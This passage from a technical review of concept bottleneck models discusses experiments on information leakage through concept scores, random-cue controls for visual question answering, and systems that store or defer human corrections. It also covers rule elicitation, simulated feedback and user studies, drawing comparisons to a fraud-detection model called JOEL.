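Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, ran a similar test on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used. For each of the ten concepts, they trained each kind of bottleneck model with only that concept. For comparison, a "concept oracle" graded the knee from the concept's true value. The table gives the error in the grade (RMSE), averaged here over the ten single-concept models.

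| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A joint model with a single concept graded the knees almost as well as one with all ten, and much better than an oracle given the true value of that concept. Its concept score, nominally a measure of something like a bone spur, must have been close to an estimate of the grade itself. Independent models did about as well as the oracle, as expected if their scores carry little information beyond the concept. Sequential models did slightly better, which is consistent with the smaller leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found without joint training. Margeloiu and colleagues note that the joint result depends on the weight of the concept loss, and they kept the weight that Koh and colleagues had chosen for ten concepts.

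They also looked for leakage in how the decision layer weighs the concepts, by measuring how much each concept contributed to each decision on the bird photographs. The joint model's contributions agreed poorly with the oracle's, with an $R^2$ of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The sequential model's $R^2$ with the oracle was 0.47. This is weaker evidence than the X-ray test because many of the 112 bird concepts are redundant, so two models without leakage could weigh them differently, and the paper doesn't report how well two oracles agree.

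Margeloiu and colleagues then mapped which parts of the image each concept score depended on. In these maps, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg colour" didn't depend on the leg. This was true of independent models as well as joint ones, so it has a different cause from the X-ray result, likely the species-level labels, which don't require the network to use the legs. The researchers acknowledge that such maps can mislead. Sinha and Zhang describe a more direct test, in which other researchers covered the part of the image that showed a concept and the models still output a value for it.

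### Accurate species from inaccurate concepts

Leakage can occur only if the decision layer has learned to use exact scores. Havasi and colleagues therefore compared "soft" models, whose decision layer receives probabilities, with "hard" models, whose decision layer is trained only on true yes-or-no labels. To make a prediction, a hard model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting decisions. In the cat and dog example, a hard model's decision layer would have been trained on "fur: yes, tail: yes" for every animal, so it could not have learned to compare 0.68 with 0.62.

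They also tried a hard "autoregressive" model, which predicts the concepts one after another, using its earlier answers. This lets it learn, for example, that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. The table shows the results on birds, in per cent. The first column of figures gives the share of photographs for which the model got all 112 concepts right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
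|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, concept weight 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The soft model with the lowest concept weight identified 82% of the birds but got all 112 concepts right for one photograph in a thousand. That contrast overstates the problem, because a decision layer that relied on the concepts could still identify a bird correctly when a few of them were wrong. Koh and colleagues' joint model, which used the same weight, got about 3% of individual concepts wrong, or three or four per photograph.

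Correcting the predicted concepts gives clearer evidence. When a program set every concept to its true value, the soft models trained jointly or sequentially still misidentified birds. Each species in this dataset has its own pattern of concepts, so a decision layer that used the concepts as named would have had enough information to identify every bird. The hard models became steadily more accurate as the program corrected more concepts. Results were similar for a hospital warning score, which adds up points for concepts such as "severe fever" that the researchers had computed from patients' vital signs.

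The autoregressive model's concept score should also be interpreted with caution. The model got all the concepts right in 81.4% of photographs and the species right in 81.7%. One would expect such close figures if the model in effect recognised the species and then filled in that species' standard concepts. The decision would still follow the concepts, but the concepts would describe the species rather than the photograph.

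Hard models lose accuracy when the list of concepts is too short, because they can't smuggle the missing information through the scores. Havasi and colleagues restored it with a side channel of extra yes-or-no units, and proposed a completeness score to measure how much the model needs one:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}$$

If the concepts $C$ supply 1.5 bits about the decision, and the concepts and the image $X$ together supply 2 bits, completeness is 0.75. Their model can also decide with or without the side channel, so a user could compare the two answers for a case to see whether information outside the named concepts changed the result. Corrections still worked well in this model, but they barely affected the hybrid models that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested in the same year. One difference is that the hybrids passed on continuous values and all their parts were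 trained jointly.

### Penalising the extra information

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reduces leakage by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows with the mutual information between the image and the concept scores, so training pushes the network to discard information it doesn't need to predict the concepts or the decision. The method works with existing bottleneck designs and needs no further labels.

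On the bird photographs, the penalty cut impurity within individual concepts, one measure of leakage, from 4.7 to 2.0 in a soft joint model. Species accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, compared with 91.9% for a network that predicts only the species. When the researchers withheld the most predictive half of the concepts, impurity in the ordinary model rose to 16.3, and the penalty reduced it only to about 13.2, far less than the missing concepts had added. For a firm that wants to limit leakage, finding the concepts its experts actually use may help more than improving the loss function.

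In the same study, as a program corrected more groups of bird concepts, the accuracy of the leaky soft joint models dipped midway before recovering, so a user who stopped there could have lost accuracy by making true corrections. With the penalty, accuracy rose at every step. Hard models also reached high accuracy eventually, but they started lower and improved slowly over the first few corrections, which are the only ones a busy person is likely to make.

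### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on concept embeddings, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. Users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy, so a practical model must get the missing information from the input, and any way of doing this counts as leakage under the usual definition.

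On this view, leakage is acceptable if it is "benign". The paper requires sufficiency, meaning that the representation contains all the information about the decision that the concepts lack. It also requires localisation, meaning that the representation keeps the information about each concept in a known place, so that a correction changes that concept and leaves the rest intact. The cat and dog model fails on localisation because the number that a person overwrites to correct "fur" also identifies the animal.

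To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the decision error after every concept has been set to its true label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{int}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_D\big(f(g(x_i\mid C:=c_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $g(x_i\mid C:=c_i)$ is the concept layer's output for case $i$ with the true concepts inserted. In the cat and dog model this loss would be 0.693, no better than guessing, so training would push the network to store the difference between the animals where inserting the true concepts can't erase it.

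In the main experiment, the models had 22 of the 112 bird concepts. The experiment compared a hybrid model, which had 500 extra unlabelled units and was trained with the new loss, with an independently trained bottleneck model, which had little leakage. Their concept AUCs were almost the same, at 93.7% and 93.9%, but the hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds and the independent model 47.6%. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, unlike hybrids of this size trained without the new loss.

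Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the hybrid still used the concepts as the independent model did. For each species, he compared the five inputs that each model's decision layer weighted most heavily. On average, the two models had 4.3 of the five in common. The average was 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starting points, and 2.0 for a hybrid without the new loss. He concludes that critics who call leaky models uninterpretable have not specified a measure that shows it.

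The overlap in weights doesn't settle whether decisions rest on the taught concepts. Five concepts with a weight of 1 can contribute at most 5 to a species' score if their values lie between 0 and 1, while 500 unlabelled units with a weight of 0.05 can contribute 25. A list of the five largest weights would contain only concepts even if the unlabelled units decided most cases. The extra 26 points of accuracy also suggest that information outside the concepts contributes to decisions, which the paper itself infers from the correction results.

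He replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, and that a partial explanation is better coming from an accurate model than an inaccurate one. This seems right for a user who wants help with the task, but less convincing for one who wants to know how the model decided. A strict yes-or-no bottleneck with too few concepts describes birds poorly, but those concepts fully explain its decision, since nothing else could have influenced it. An auditor who needs to know whether a loan model used an applicant's postcode would have reason to prefer the less accurate model.

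Espinosa Zarlenga does not try to rebut the safety objections to leakage. Leaked information can include shortcuts, such as a background that happens to correlate with a species, and he regards this as a legitimate concern about neural networks in general. He also accepts that leakage can make corrections much less effective when new cases differ from the training data. Both objections matter for fraud data because it changes constantly.

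### Meaningless explanations as a control

The tests so far concern what a trained model uses. Other experiments test whether training on human explanations works because of their content.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studies models that answer questions about photographs. Such models often ignore the photograph and give the answer that was most common for that kind of question in training. On a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test, an ordinary model was right 40.1% of the time. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved on this by using human cues about which parts of an image matter. HINT trains the model to depend most on the regions that people looked at, and SCR penalises it when the right answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one.

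Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with cues that pointed to the wrong regions, by inverting the human importance scores, and with random cues.

| Cues used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted human cues | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Human cues raised accuracy by about eight or nine points over the ordinary model, but random cues raised it about as much, and no difference between the kinds of cue was statistically significant. Versions of the same method trained with human cues and with meaningless cues were both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions. The gain came from disrupting what the model had learned about common answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to 74% with HINT and 76% with SCR, and both methods made the model worse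 on a dataset whose common answers stay the same from training to test. The model reached 48.9% accuracy without any cues when trained with an added loss, on 1% of the data, that pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero.

Models trained with human cues were slightly better than the others at basing correct answers on relevant regions, though they did so for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. The cues did not cause the improvement in the answers themselves, although the headline figures alone could have suggested that they did.

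*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that evaluations of these methods are flawed because many training and test questions concern objects that the model's image features don't capture. It finds that a common way of matching cues to objects marks 5.4 objects per question as relevant when only 2.6 are. Such noisy cues could explain why human cues did no better than random ones in the 2020 experiment, but not why random cues raised accuracy by eight points, so the random-cue control is still necessary.

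Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, sorted the uses of explanations in text tasks by whether the explanation is a target the model learns to produce, an input it reads, or a constraint on what it may learn. TED's two-output network and JOEL's concept loss both use explanations as targets. Hase and Bansal cite four earlier studies of language models trained to produce people's written explanations alongside their answers, and none found that the answers improved.

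They considered explanations more promising as inputs, and built a system that looks up explanations of past cases and supplies them with each new case. On an artificial task, designed to let them control how informative the explanations were, this system was more than 95% accurate, while models without explanations stayed below 65%. On three real datasets with human explanations, the lookup did not improve results. They suggest that explanations help only when several conditions hold at once, and that each real dataset fails at least one. For example, a large language model may already contain the information in the explanation. A fraud network starts without such information, so the negative result may not carry over to JOEL.

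Hase and Bansal also warn that explanations people write for a particular case often give away the answer, so an apparent improvement in the model may just be the work of the person who labelled the case. Concepts such as "nothing suspicious" carry the same risk, because an analyst who corrects that concept has more or less made the fraud decision herself.

In recent work on concept models, Galliamov and colleagues ran a similar control, replacing between 4 and 64 of the bird concepts with random ones and measuring average accuracy over a full sequence of corrections. For the ordinary soft model, accuracy fell from 54.4% with no random concepts to 50.7% with 16 and 32.1% with 64, so the content of the concepts clearly mattered once corrections began. Adding the penalty on extra information gave higher accuracy with up to 32 random concepts and slightly lower accuracy with 64. The figures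 are noisy, since one version scored 53.1% with 8 random concepts and 60.2% with 16. Because they average over corrections, they don't show how random concepts affect a model's decisions without corrections.

The simplest way to test whether an improvement comes from the concepts is to shuffle the concept labels between cases. Each concept then occurs as often as before but has no connection with the case. This control is most useful for a parallel model, such as the one that beat Koh and colleagues' decision-only model on birds. If shuffled labels gave the same improvement, it would come from the extra training task and not from the concepts. In a hierarchical model, the decision has to pass through the concepts, so shuffled labels should do obvious harm, as Park and colleagues' randomly flipped labels did. Showing that a hierarchical model beats its shuffled version would therefore prove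 little unless it was also compared with a decision-only model.

### What the tests rule out, and for which models

Each of these experiments blocks a particular inference from good results.

| Test | Inference that it rules out | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or random concepts | Accurate decisions show that the concepts are informative | Digit classifiers |
| One concept, or too few | A decision computed from concept scores uses only those concepts | Artificial data, knee X-rays |
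| True concepts inserted by a program | Accurate concept predictions make corrections safe | Birds, hospital warning scores |
| Inverted or random cues | A gain after training on human explanations comes from their content | Answers to questions about photographs |

None of these experiments used a model that people had taught by correcting its concepts. The closest is Shrestha and colleagues' test, in which engineers further trained an existing model on cues from people, much as JOEL's second stage did with the analysts' labels. In that test, the gain in accuracy did not require the human content of the cues.

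JOEL trains jointly, passes probabilities to its decision layer and has a short list of concepts, which are the features that produced leakage elsewhere. Its designers were careful not to claim that the network uses the concepts' meaning, but they published no test of whether it does. A simple test would compare how well the analysts' labels for a concept and the network's scores for it separate fraud from legitimate payments. Among the payments that Bento and colleagues describe, analysts found a suspicious email address in 30.2% of frauds and 18.9% of legitimate payments, so their labels for that concept alone separate the two with an AUC of only about 0.56. If a network's score for "suspicious email" separated the same payments with an AUC of 0.75, most of the difference would probably be leakage, although some could reflect degrees of suspicion that a yes-or-no label can't record. Measuring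 this before and after human teaching would show whether the analysts' corrections had made the scores match the concepts better or had only changed them.

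## Systems that keep and reuse human corrections

A test-time correction changes only one decision, and Koh and colleagues left open how models might learn from such corrections. JOEL's human teaching was one way to do this. Other systems turn a correction into a penalty for using a concept, store it for similar cases, or use an expert's past answers to learn when to ask the expert again. In most of the experiments, a program made the corrections using the true labels, which is a much easier test than correction by people.

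### Penalising the use of a concept

A model can detect every concept correctly and still base its decision on the wrong one. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a dataset to study this problem. They called it CLEVR-Hans, partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. It consists of computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The smaller version has three classes:

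- A large cube and a large cylinder. In the training images, the large cube is always grey.
- A small sphere and a small metal cube. In the training images, the small sphere is always metal.
- A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no misleading attribute.

The validation images have the same misleading attributes as the training images. In the test images, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. A model that has learned "large grey cube" will therefore do well on the validation images but badly on the test images.

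The system has two parts. The first makes a table of the shape, size, colour, material and position of each object in the scene. The second predicts the class from this table. The researchers trained the first part in advance and corrected only the second. To explain a decision, they use integrated gradients to estimate how much each table entry contributed to it. This method moves the entries gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect of each one on the output.

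The user replies with a table of the same shape, marking each entry 1 if it should matter and 0 if it shouldn't. If $A_{id}$ is the user's mark for entry $d$ in image $i$, and $\hat e_{id}$ is the model's estimated importance for it, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_D+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{d}\left(A_{id}-\hat e_{id}\right)^2$$

In an invented example, the model gives "large" an importance of 0.3, "cube" 0.2 and "grey" 0.8, and the user marks them 1, 1 and 0. The squared differences are 0.49, 0.64 and 0.64, which add up to a penalty of 1.77 before weighting. Training lowers this penalty by making the decision depend more on size and shape and less on colour.

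A user who knows only what is wrong can mark the entries that should *not* matter. The added term is then

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_d\left(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{id}}\sum_k\log \hat y_{ik}\right)^2$$

where $z_{id}$ is the table entry and $\hat y_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. If a small change in "grey" has no effect on the class probabilities, the penalty for it is zero. One instruction, "never use grey", can cover every image in the dataset.

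The table shows accuracy on the three-class version, in per cent.

| Model | Feedback | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | None | 99.6 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary image network | Location of the relevant objects | 99.7 | 70.8 |
| Two-part model | None | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Two-part model | True class rules | 100.0 | 91.3 |

Pointing out the relevant objects barely helped the image network, because a cube's colour and its shape occupy the same pixels. Feedback about named attributes can separate the two, and it raised the two-part model's test accuracy by nearly ten points. In a seven-class version, feedback about objects raised the image network's accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, and feedback about attributes raised the two-part model's from 91.0% to 95.0%.

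A program, not a person, generated all of this feedback from the rules that define the classes. For the 91.3% result, it supplied the complete and correct rule for the training images, so the experiment is closer to explanation supervision than to a user noticing one mistake. The average distance between the model's explanations and the true rules also fell by 73%, but the added loss directly trains the model to reduce that distance. The test accuracy is therefore more independent evidence that the model had stopped relying on the misleading attributes.

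A separate test used the instruction "never use grey", which is closer to what a real user might say, although a program again supplied it. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes have equal numbers of test images, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The model may wrongly assign more images to the first class because it now accepts large cubes of any colour. Results varied widely between the five training runs, so the size of this loss is uncertain. Still, a correction that applies everywhere can cause new mistakes, so engineers should check every class after adding one.

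### A memory of corrected cases

The correction memory of Steinmann and colleagues, described earlier, compares each new case with the closest stored mistake and reuses that mistake's correction if the encodings of the two cases lie within a threshold distance. A case's encoding is the input to the last layer of the concept network. The researchers choose the largest threshold at which reusing corrections does not lower accuracy on the training data.

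The researchers tested the memory on three tasks, using a program to supply corrections from the true labels. In the bird task, the program supplied corrections for photographs from the test set, and the system reused those corrections on altered copies of the same photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones. The other two tasks were to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. In one, they had removed 95% of the training images of the digit 9. In the other, the digits' colours were misleading because they matched particular digits only in training.

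The table shows decision accuracy as a percentage. "Matched cases" are cases where the system applied a stored correction. The retrained model is the original network after further training on the same corrected cases.

| Task | Original | With memory | Retrained | Matched cases, before and after | Mistakes left unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 5.0 → 88.7 | 87 |
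| Digits with few 9s | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 22.5 → 93.7 | 64 |
| Coloured digits | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 | 20.1 → 85.9 | 73 |

The memory worked very well on the cases it matched, but it missed most of the model's mistakes. It applied a stored correction to only about 1 to 3% of correct predictions. Retraining on the same corrections gave higher accuracy than the memory on two of the three tasks, by 6 points on the birds and 13 on the coloured digits, but it needed several passes through the data. After a single pass, the retrained model was less accurate than the memory on all three tasks.

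These results suggest that updating the weights, as in JOEL, is often the better use of corrections if a firm can afford the training. But a user can inspect the entries in the memory, and an engineer can delete a wrong correction. Removing the influence of one wrong label from a retrained network is much harder.

The bird test is easy for the memory, because each "similar case" is another version of a photograph that the program has already corrected. The paper reports that average concept accuracy on the birds rose from 94.7% to 98.7%, which doesn't fit its other figures. The system applied stored corrections to about 289 of roughly 6,000 photographs and raised concept accuracy on those from 86.4% to 99.0%. That would raise the overall average only to about 95.3%. The decision figures are consistent with each other, so 98.7% is probably a misprint.

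Stored corrections help only when mistakes recur. On the ordinary digit dataset, the original model was already 97.7% accurate, and its few mistakes had little in common. The memory matched no cases, so accuracy stayed the same. In another test, a model trained on handwritten digits judged photographs of house numbers. Stored corrections raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 57.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. Even on the photographs that matched the memory, its accuracy after correction was only 60.8%. Here too, a program made the corrections, although the paper calls them "human-generated".

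The same memory can help decide which cases a person should check. The system flags a new case if enough stored mistakes lie close to it. On ordinary bird photographs, this found the model's mistakes about as well as flagging low-confidence predictions did, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.84. It did better, 0.85 to 0.77, when the training photographs had a coloured patch that identified the species and the test photographs did not. On the ordinary digits, where mistakes were isolated, it did much worse, 0.65 to 0.93. Choosing between the two methods therefore requires some idea of whether the model's errors are systematic.

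A correction can also spread to other concepts in the same case. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026), switching off a general concept such as "animal" also switches off "dog" and the other concepts that the model places beneath it. The user doesn't have to correct each one, but she may also remove a concept that was right if the model has placed it wrongly.

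### Asking an expert who may be wrong

Steinmann and colleagues assume that users correct concepts accurately, but a wrong correction does lasting harm if it is stored. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its model learns from a record of what an expert got right and wrong to predict when the expert's answer is likely to be better than its own. It does not store corrections for reuse.

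Each concept output has an extra option, "ask the expert", and so does the final decision. If the model chooses it, the system uses the expert's answer, whether right or wrong. Let $k$ be the true label, $m$ the model's answer, $h$ the expert's answer and $\lambda$ the cost of asking, between 0 and 1. The ideal loss for one concept or decision is

$$\ell=\begin{cases}\mathbb{1}[m\neq k] & \text{if the model answers}\\[2pt] \lambda+\mathbb{1}[h\neq k] & \text{if the model asks}\end{cases}$$

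where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On average, asking is worthwhile when the model's chance of being wrong is greater than the expert's chance of being wrong plus $\lambda$. Suppose the model is 70% sure that a bird's belly is grey, the expert is right about such birds 95% of the time, and asking costs 0.1. The expected loss is 0.30 if the model answers and 0.15 if it asks, so it should ask.

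By the same rule, the model should consult a less accurate expert less often. If the expert is equally accurate on every case, the model should consult them only when its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it should consult a perfect expert when its confidence is below 90%, and an expert who is right 80% of the time when its confidence is below 70%. It should never consult an expert who is right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no concept, because its confidence in the likelier answer is always at least 50%. JOEL's three analysts were right about fraud 60 to 64% of the time in their preliminary test, so a system following this rule with the same $\lambda$ would hardly ever consult them.

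Training cannot minimise this loss directly, because small changes to the weights usually leave the number of mistakes unchanged. Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth substitute that rewards the model for answering correctly and for asking the expert in cases where the expert was right. They prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the ideal loss, provided that training keeps the concept and decision parts separate. Engineers need both the true labels and the expert's own answers to the training cases. With enough of these answers, the model could learn that one birdwatcher is reliable on beaks but not on tails, so it may ask the wrong questions if another birdwatcher takes over.

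In the bird experiment, a program simulated the expert. It always gave the correct species, but it drew its concept answers at random, based on how certain the dataset's annotators had said they were. When the penalty for asking the expert was 0.05 or less, the model passed on nearly every species decision, so accuracy was close to 100%. The model made 75% of the species decisions itself when the penalty was 0.1, and 89% when it was 0.5.

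When the model was penalised more for asking a person, letting it ask about concepts as well as species gave no clear improvement in species accuracy. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring concepts to a person who may be wrong about them has no advantage. By contrast, most experiments on concept bottleneck models assume perfect corrections and report large gains from them.

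The result may be too pessimistic for other datasets. The "true" bird concepts describe the species rather than the photograph, and some of the simulated expert's mistakes were about parts of the bird not visible in the photograph. A real birdwatcher could correctly report what is in the picture without seeing a hidden belly. An expert can also help more when the network predicts the concepts poorly, as JOEL did when tested on the analysts' labels.

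In one example from the bird data, a photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model asked the expert about 5 of the 112 concepts. The expert got some of them wrong, but the answers still corrected the predicted species. The robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues also supports asking selectively, since their fallible simulated expert helped most when it made a single correction.

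Another experiment used category labels that real people had already given to CIFAR-10 photographs, while a program supplied the true concepts whenever the model asked for them. The 16 concepts could not separate some categories, such as cats and deer. The table shows the accuracy of the final decision when the model could ask without penalty.

| What the model could ask about | Accuracy |
|---|---|
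| Concepts only | 90.7% |
| Decision only | 91.9% |
| Both | 98.4% |

The model with both options still made about 82% of the final decisions itself. When the penalty for asking was 0.5, its accuracy fell to 82.9%. The people's labels let the system recover from a list of concepts that was too short, which correcting concepts can't do. However, these people labelled the photographs in advance, without seeing the model's predictions. People who saw a confident prediction might have made different mistakes.

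### Rules written by real users

*Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation* (Nikitin and Kaski, 2021) reports two small studies with real people. A user who sees a wrong prediction writes a rule that gives the right answer, instead of ticking a concept. For a product review, the rule might be "if the text contains 'stopped working', the review is negative". The idea came from work with a telecom company, where maintenance experts could state their own rules of thumb and those rules improved the model's predictions.

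The system keeps every rule and lets it contribute to later predictions:

$$C(x)=\alpha\,C_{hist}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_i \theta_i\,\mathrm{sim}(x_i,x)\,f_i(x)\right)$$

Here $C_{hist}$ is the original model, $f_i$ is a user's rule, $x_i$ is the case for which the user wrote it, and $\theta_i$ is the rule's learned weight. The similarity term gives a rule more influence on cases like $x_i$, much like the distance threshold in Steinmann and colleagues' memory but without a sharp cutoff. $\alpha$ sets the weight of the original model relative to the rules.

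In the first study, ten people wrote rules to separate two classes of artificial data. The researchers changed the pattern between training and testing, so the original model got every test case wrong. With the participants' rules, accuracy on the test data was 99.8%, and accuracy on the old data did not fall significantly. People with little experience of the data tended to write overcomplicated rules and change them often, while experienced users wrote simple, precise ones.

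A simulation of the same problem compared rules with ordinary labels. A program created the "experts" by fitting small decision trees to about 30% of the old and new data combined.

| Feedback | Accuracy on old data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Labels for new cases | 0% | 100% |
| Rules | 100% | 88% |

Training on labels for the new cases made the model forget everything it had learned about the old ones. Rules largely avoided this, partly because the simulated experts had already seen both kinds of data. Human teaching in JOEL carried the same risk of forgetting.

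The second study used real text. The researchers took an original model trained to tell positive from negative film reviews and applied it to reviews on 25 other topics, such as electronics and groceries. Ten participants saw each review with its correct class and the model's prediction, and wrote 281 rules in total, many of which simply checked for a phrase. For most topics, the model with rules was more accurate than both the original model and the model that learned from labels. For reviews of jewellery and watches, it was also more accurate than a model trained on that topic.

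These gains came from small adjustments. In the examples that Nikitin and Kaski highlight, $\alpha$ was about 0.85, so the rules could change the model's score by at most 15 percentage points. If the original model gives a review a 55% chance of being positive and the rules give it 10%, the combined score is 0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 48%, and the answer changes to "negative". The rules could reverse a prediction only if the original score was between about 41% and 59%, so they couldn't correct a confident mistake.

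The two studies are good evidence that ordinary users can write feedback that remains useful on later cases. They measured only decisions, so they don't show whether the rules also make good explanations. Writing a rule probably takes longer than giving a label, so a full comparison would give both groups the same amount of time. The participants also knew the correct class of each review, whereas a fraud analyst has to explain a judgement that may be wrong.

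### What simulated corrections leave out

Simulated feedback is normal in this field. Stammer and colleagues cite three earlier papers that simulated users in the same way. Steinmann and colleagues call perfectly correct feedback a common assumption, and defend it by arguing that people can usually identify a concept, such as a bird's colour, more easily than a class, such as its species. That is reasonable for colours, but less so for "suspicious customer", which is itself a judgement about fraud.

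Some recent papers use the word "human" for corrections in which no person took part. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, have one model describe an image in words and another classify the image from that description alone. In their test of "human intervention", a program adds a phrase to the description. It chooses the phrase that ranks highest for the image's true class, whether or not the image shows that feature. On images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, this raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points:

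| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

The program uses the correct answer to choose the phrase, so the result shows that the classifier responds to hints about the answer, but not how much a person would help by describing what she sees. A useful control would add the top phrase of a wrong class. If that changed predictions just as easily, a careless user could lower accuracy as much as a careful one could raise it.

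Many users would find it more natural to type corrections in plain language. In *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model makes the decision from the names of the predicted concepts, and the user can reply to it. For a photograph of a crested auklet, a seabird, the user might write that the bird has a forward-arching feather on its head, even if the list of concepts doesn't include one. The message stays in the conversation and can affect later answers there, but it doesn't update the model for other users. The feather is so distinctive that mentioning it nearly identifies the bird, so a fair test of such corrections would need people who don't know the species.

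Automatic concept labels can make the problem worse. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes concepts for each class. An object detector then searches each training image only for the concepts proposed for its true class and marks which ones appear. If researchers used these labels to simulate corrections, no person would have checked the concepts, and the labels would partly reveal the true class. Park and colleagues also found that even moderate errors in the training labels make later corrections less effective.

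Simulated corrections are still useful for testing whether a model can use accurate information at all, and they are easy to produce and repeat. If perfect corrections don't improve the model's decisions, there is little point in recruiting experts. But a simulation program is given the wrong concepts, whereas a person has to find them. Steinmann and colleagues also note that people, unlike programs, lose focus when they have to give the same feedback repeatedly.

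Researchers could make simulations more realistic without running a new user study for every model. Several people would label the concepts in a set of test cases once, and researchers would record their answers and response times, then replay the answers to each new system. The CIFAR-10 experiment used people's category labels this way. Recorded answers would include people's actual mistakes and disagreements, but not their responses to a model's prediction. Studying those responses requires an experiment in which people see the model's output before they decide.

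## Whether people decide better with correctable concepts

A few researchers have shown people a model's output, sometimes with concepts they could correct, and scored the decisions people then made.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with volunteers from an online recruitment site. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten cases without learning which answers were right. The researchers divided the participants into four groups, which saw:

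- no output from the model
- the model's decision only
- the decision and six concepts, in boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't
- the same display, but with boxes that participants could click to change a concept and see whether the decision changed

The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Both models were independently trained concept bottlenecks. Experts used examples to guide the language models that labeled the email concepts. For the birds, the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand.

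They also selected the cases so that the model was right on eight of every ten. Someone who accepted all its decisions would therefore score 80%.

| Task | No support | Decision only | Decision and concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none but didn't differ significantly from one another. With sparrows, the decision alone wasn't significantly better than no support (p = 0.51). Fixed concepts (p = 0.016) and editable concepts (p = 0.005) were, but neither was significantly better than the decision alone.

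The best groups scored three points more than they would have by always agreeing with the model. That margin depends on how often the model is wrong. On its full test set, the email model was right 92% of the time, so a person who accepted all its answers would do better there than any group did on the harder examples selected for the experiment.

The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 participants in the sparrow experiment, 196 of them for failing attention checks. Of those who failed, 130 were in the unaided group and only 9 were in the group with editable concepts. If inattentive people also classify birds badly, these exclusions raised the unaided group's score the most, and the real benefit of support may be larger than the table shows.

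### Adding concepts to a bare decision

Concepts could be most useful when the model is wrong, because a user who sees a wrong concept might doubt the decision. The email experiment supports this. On emails the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the decision (p = 0.047).

The sparrow experiment gives no sign that seeing concepts protected people from the model's errors. The published averages imply that on photographs the model got wrong, unaided people were right roughly 69% of the time, people who saw the model's decision 55%, people who also saw fixed concepts 50%, and people who could edit the concepts 60%. None of these differences was significant. The gain came from photographs the model got right, where accuracy rose from 74% without support to 85% with the decision and about 90% with concepts.

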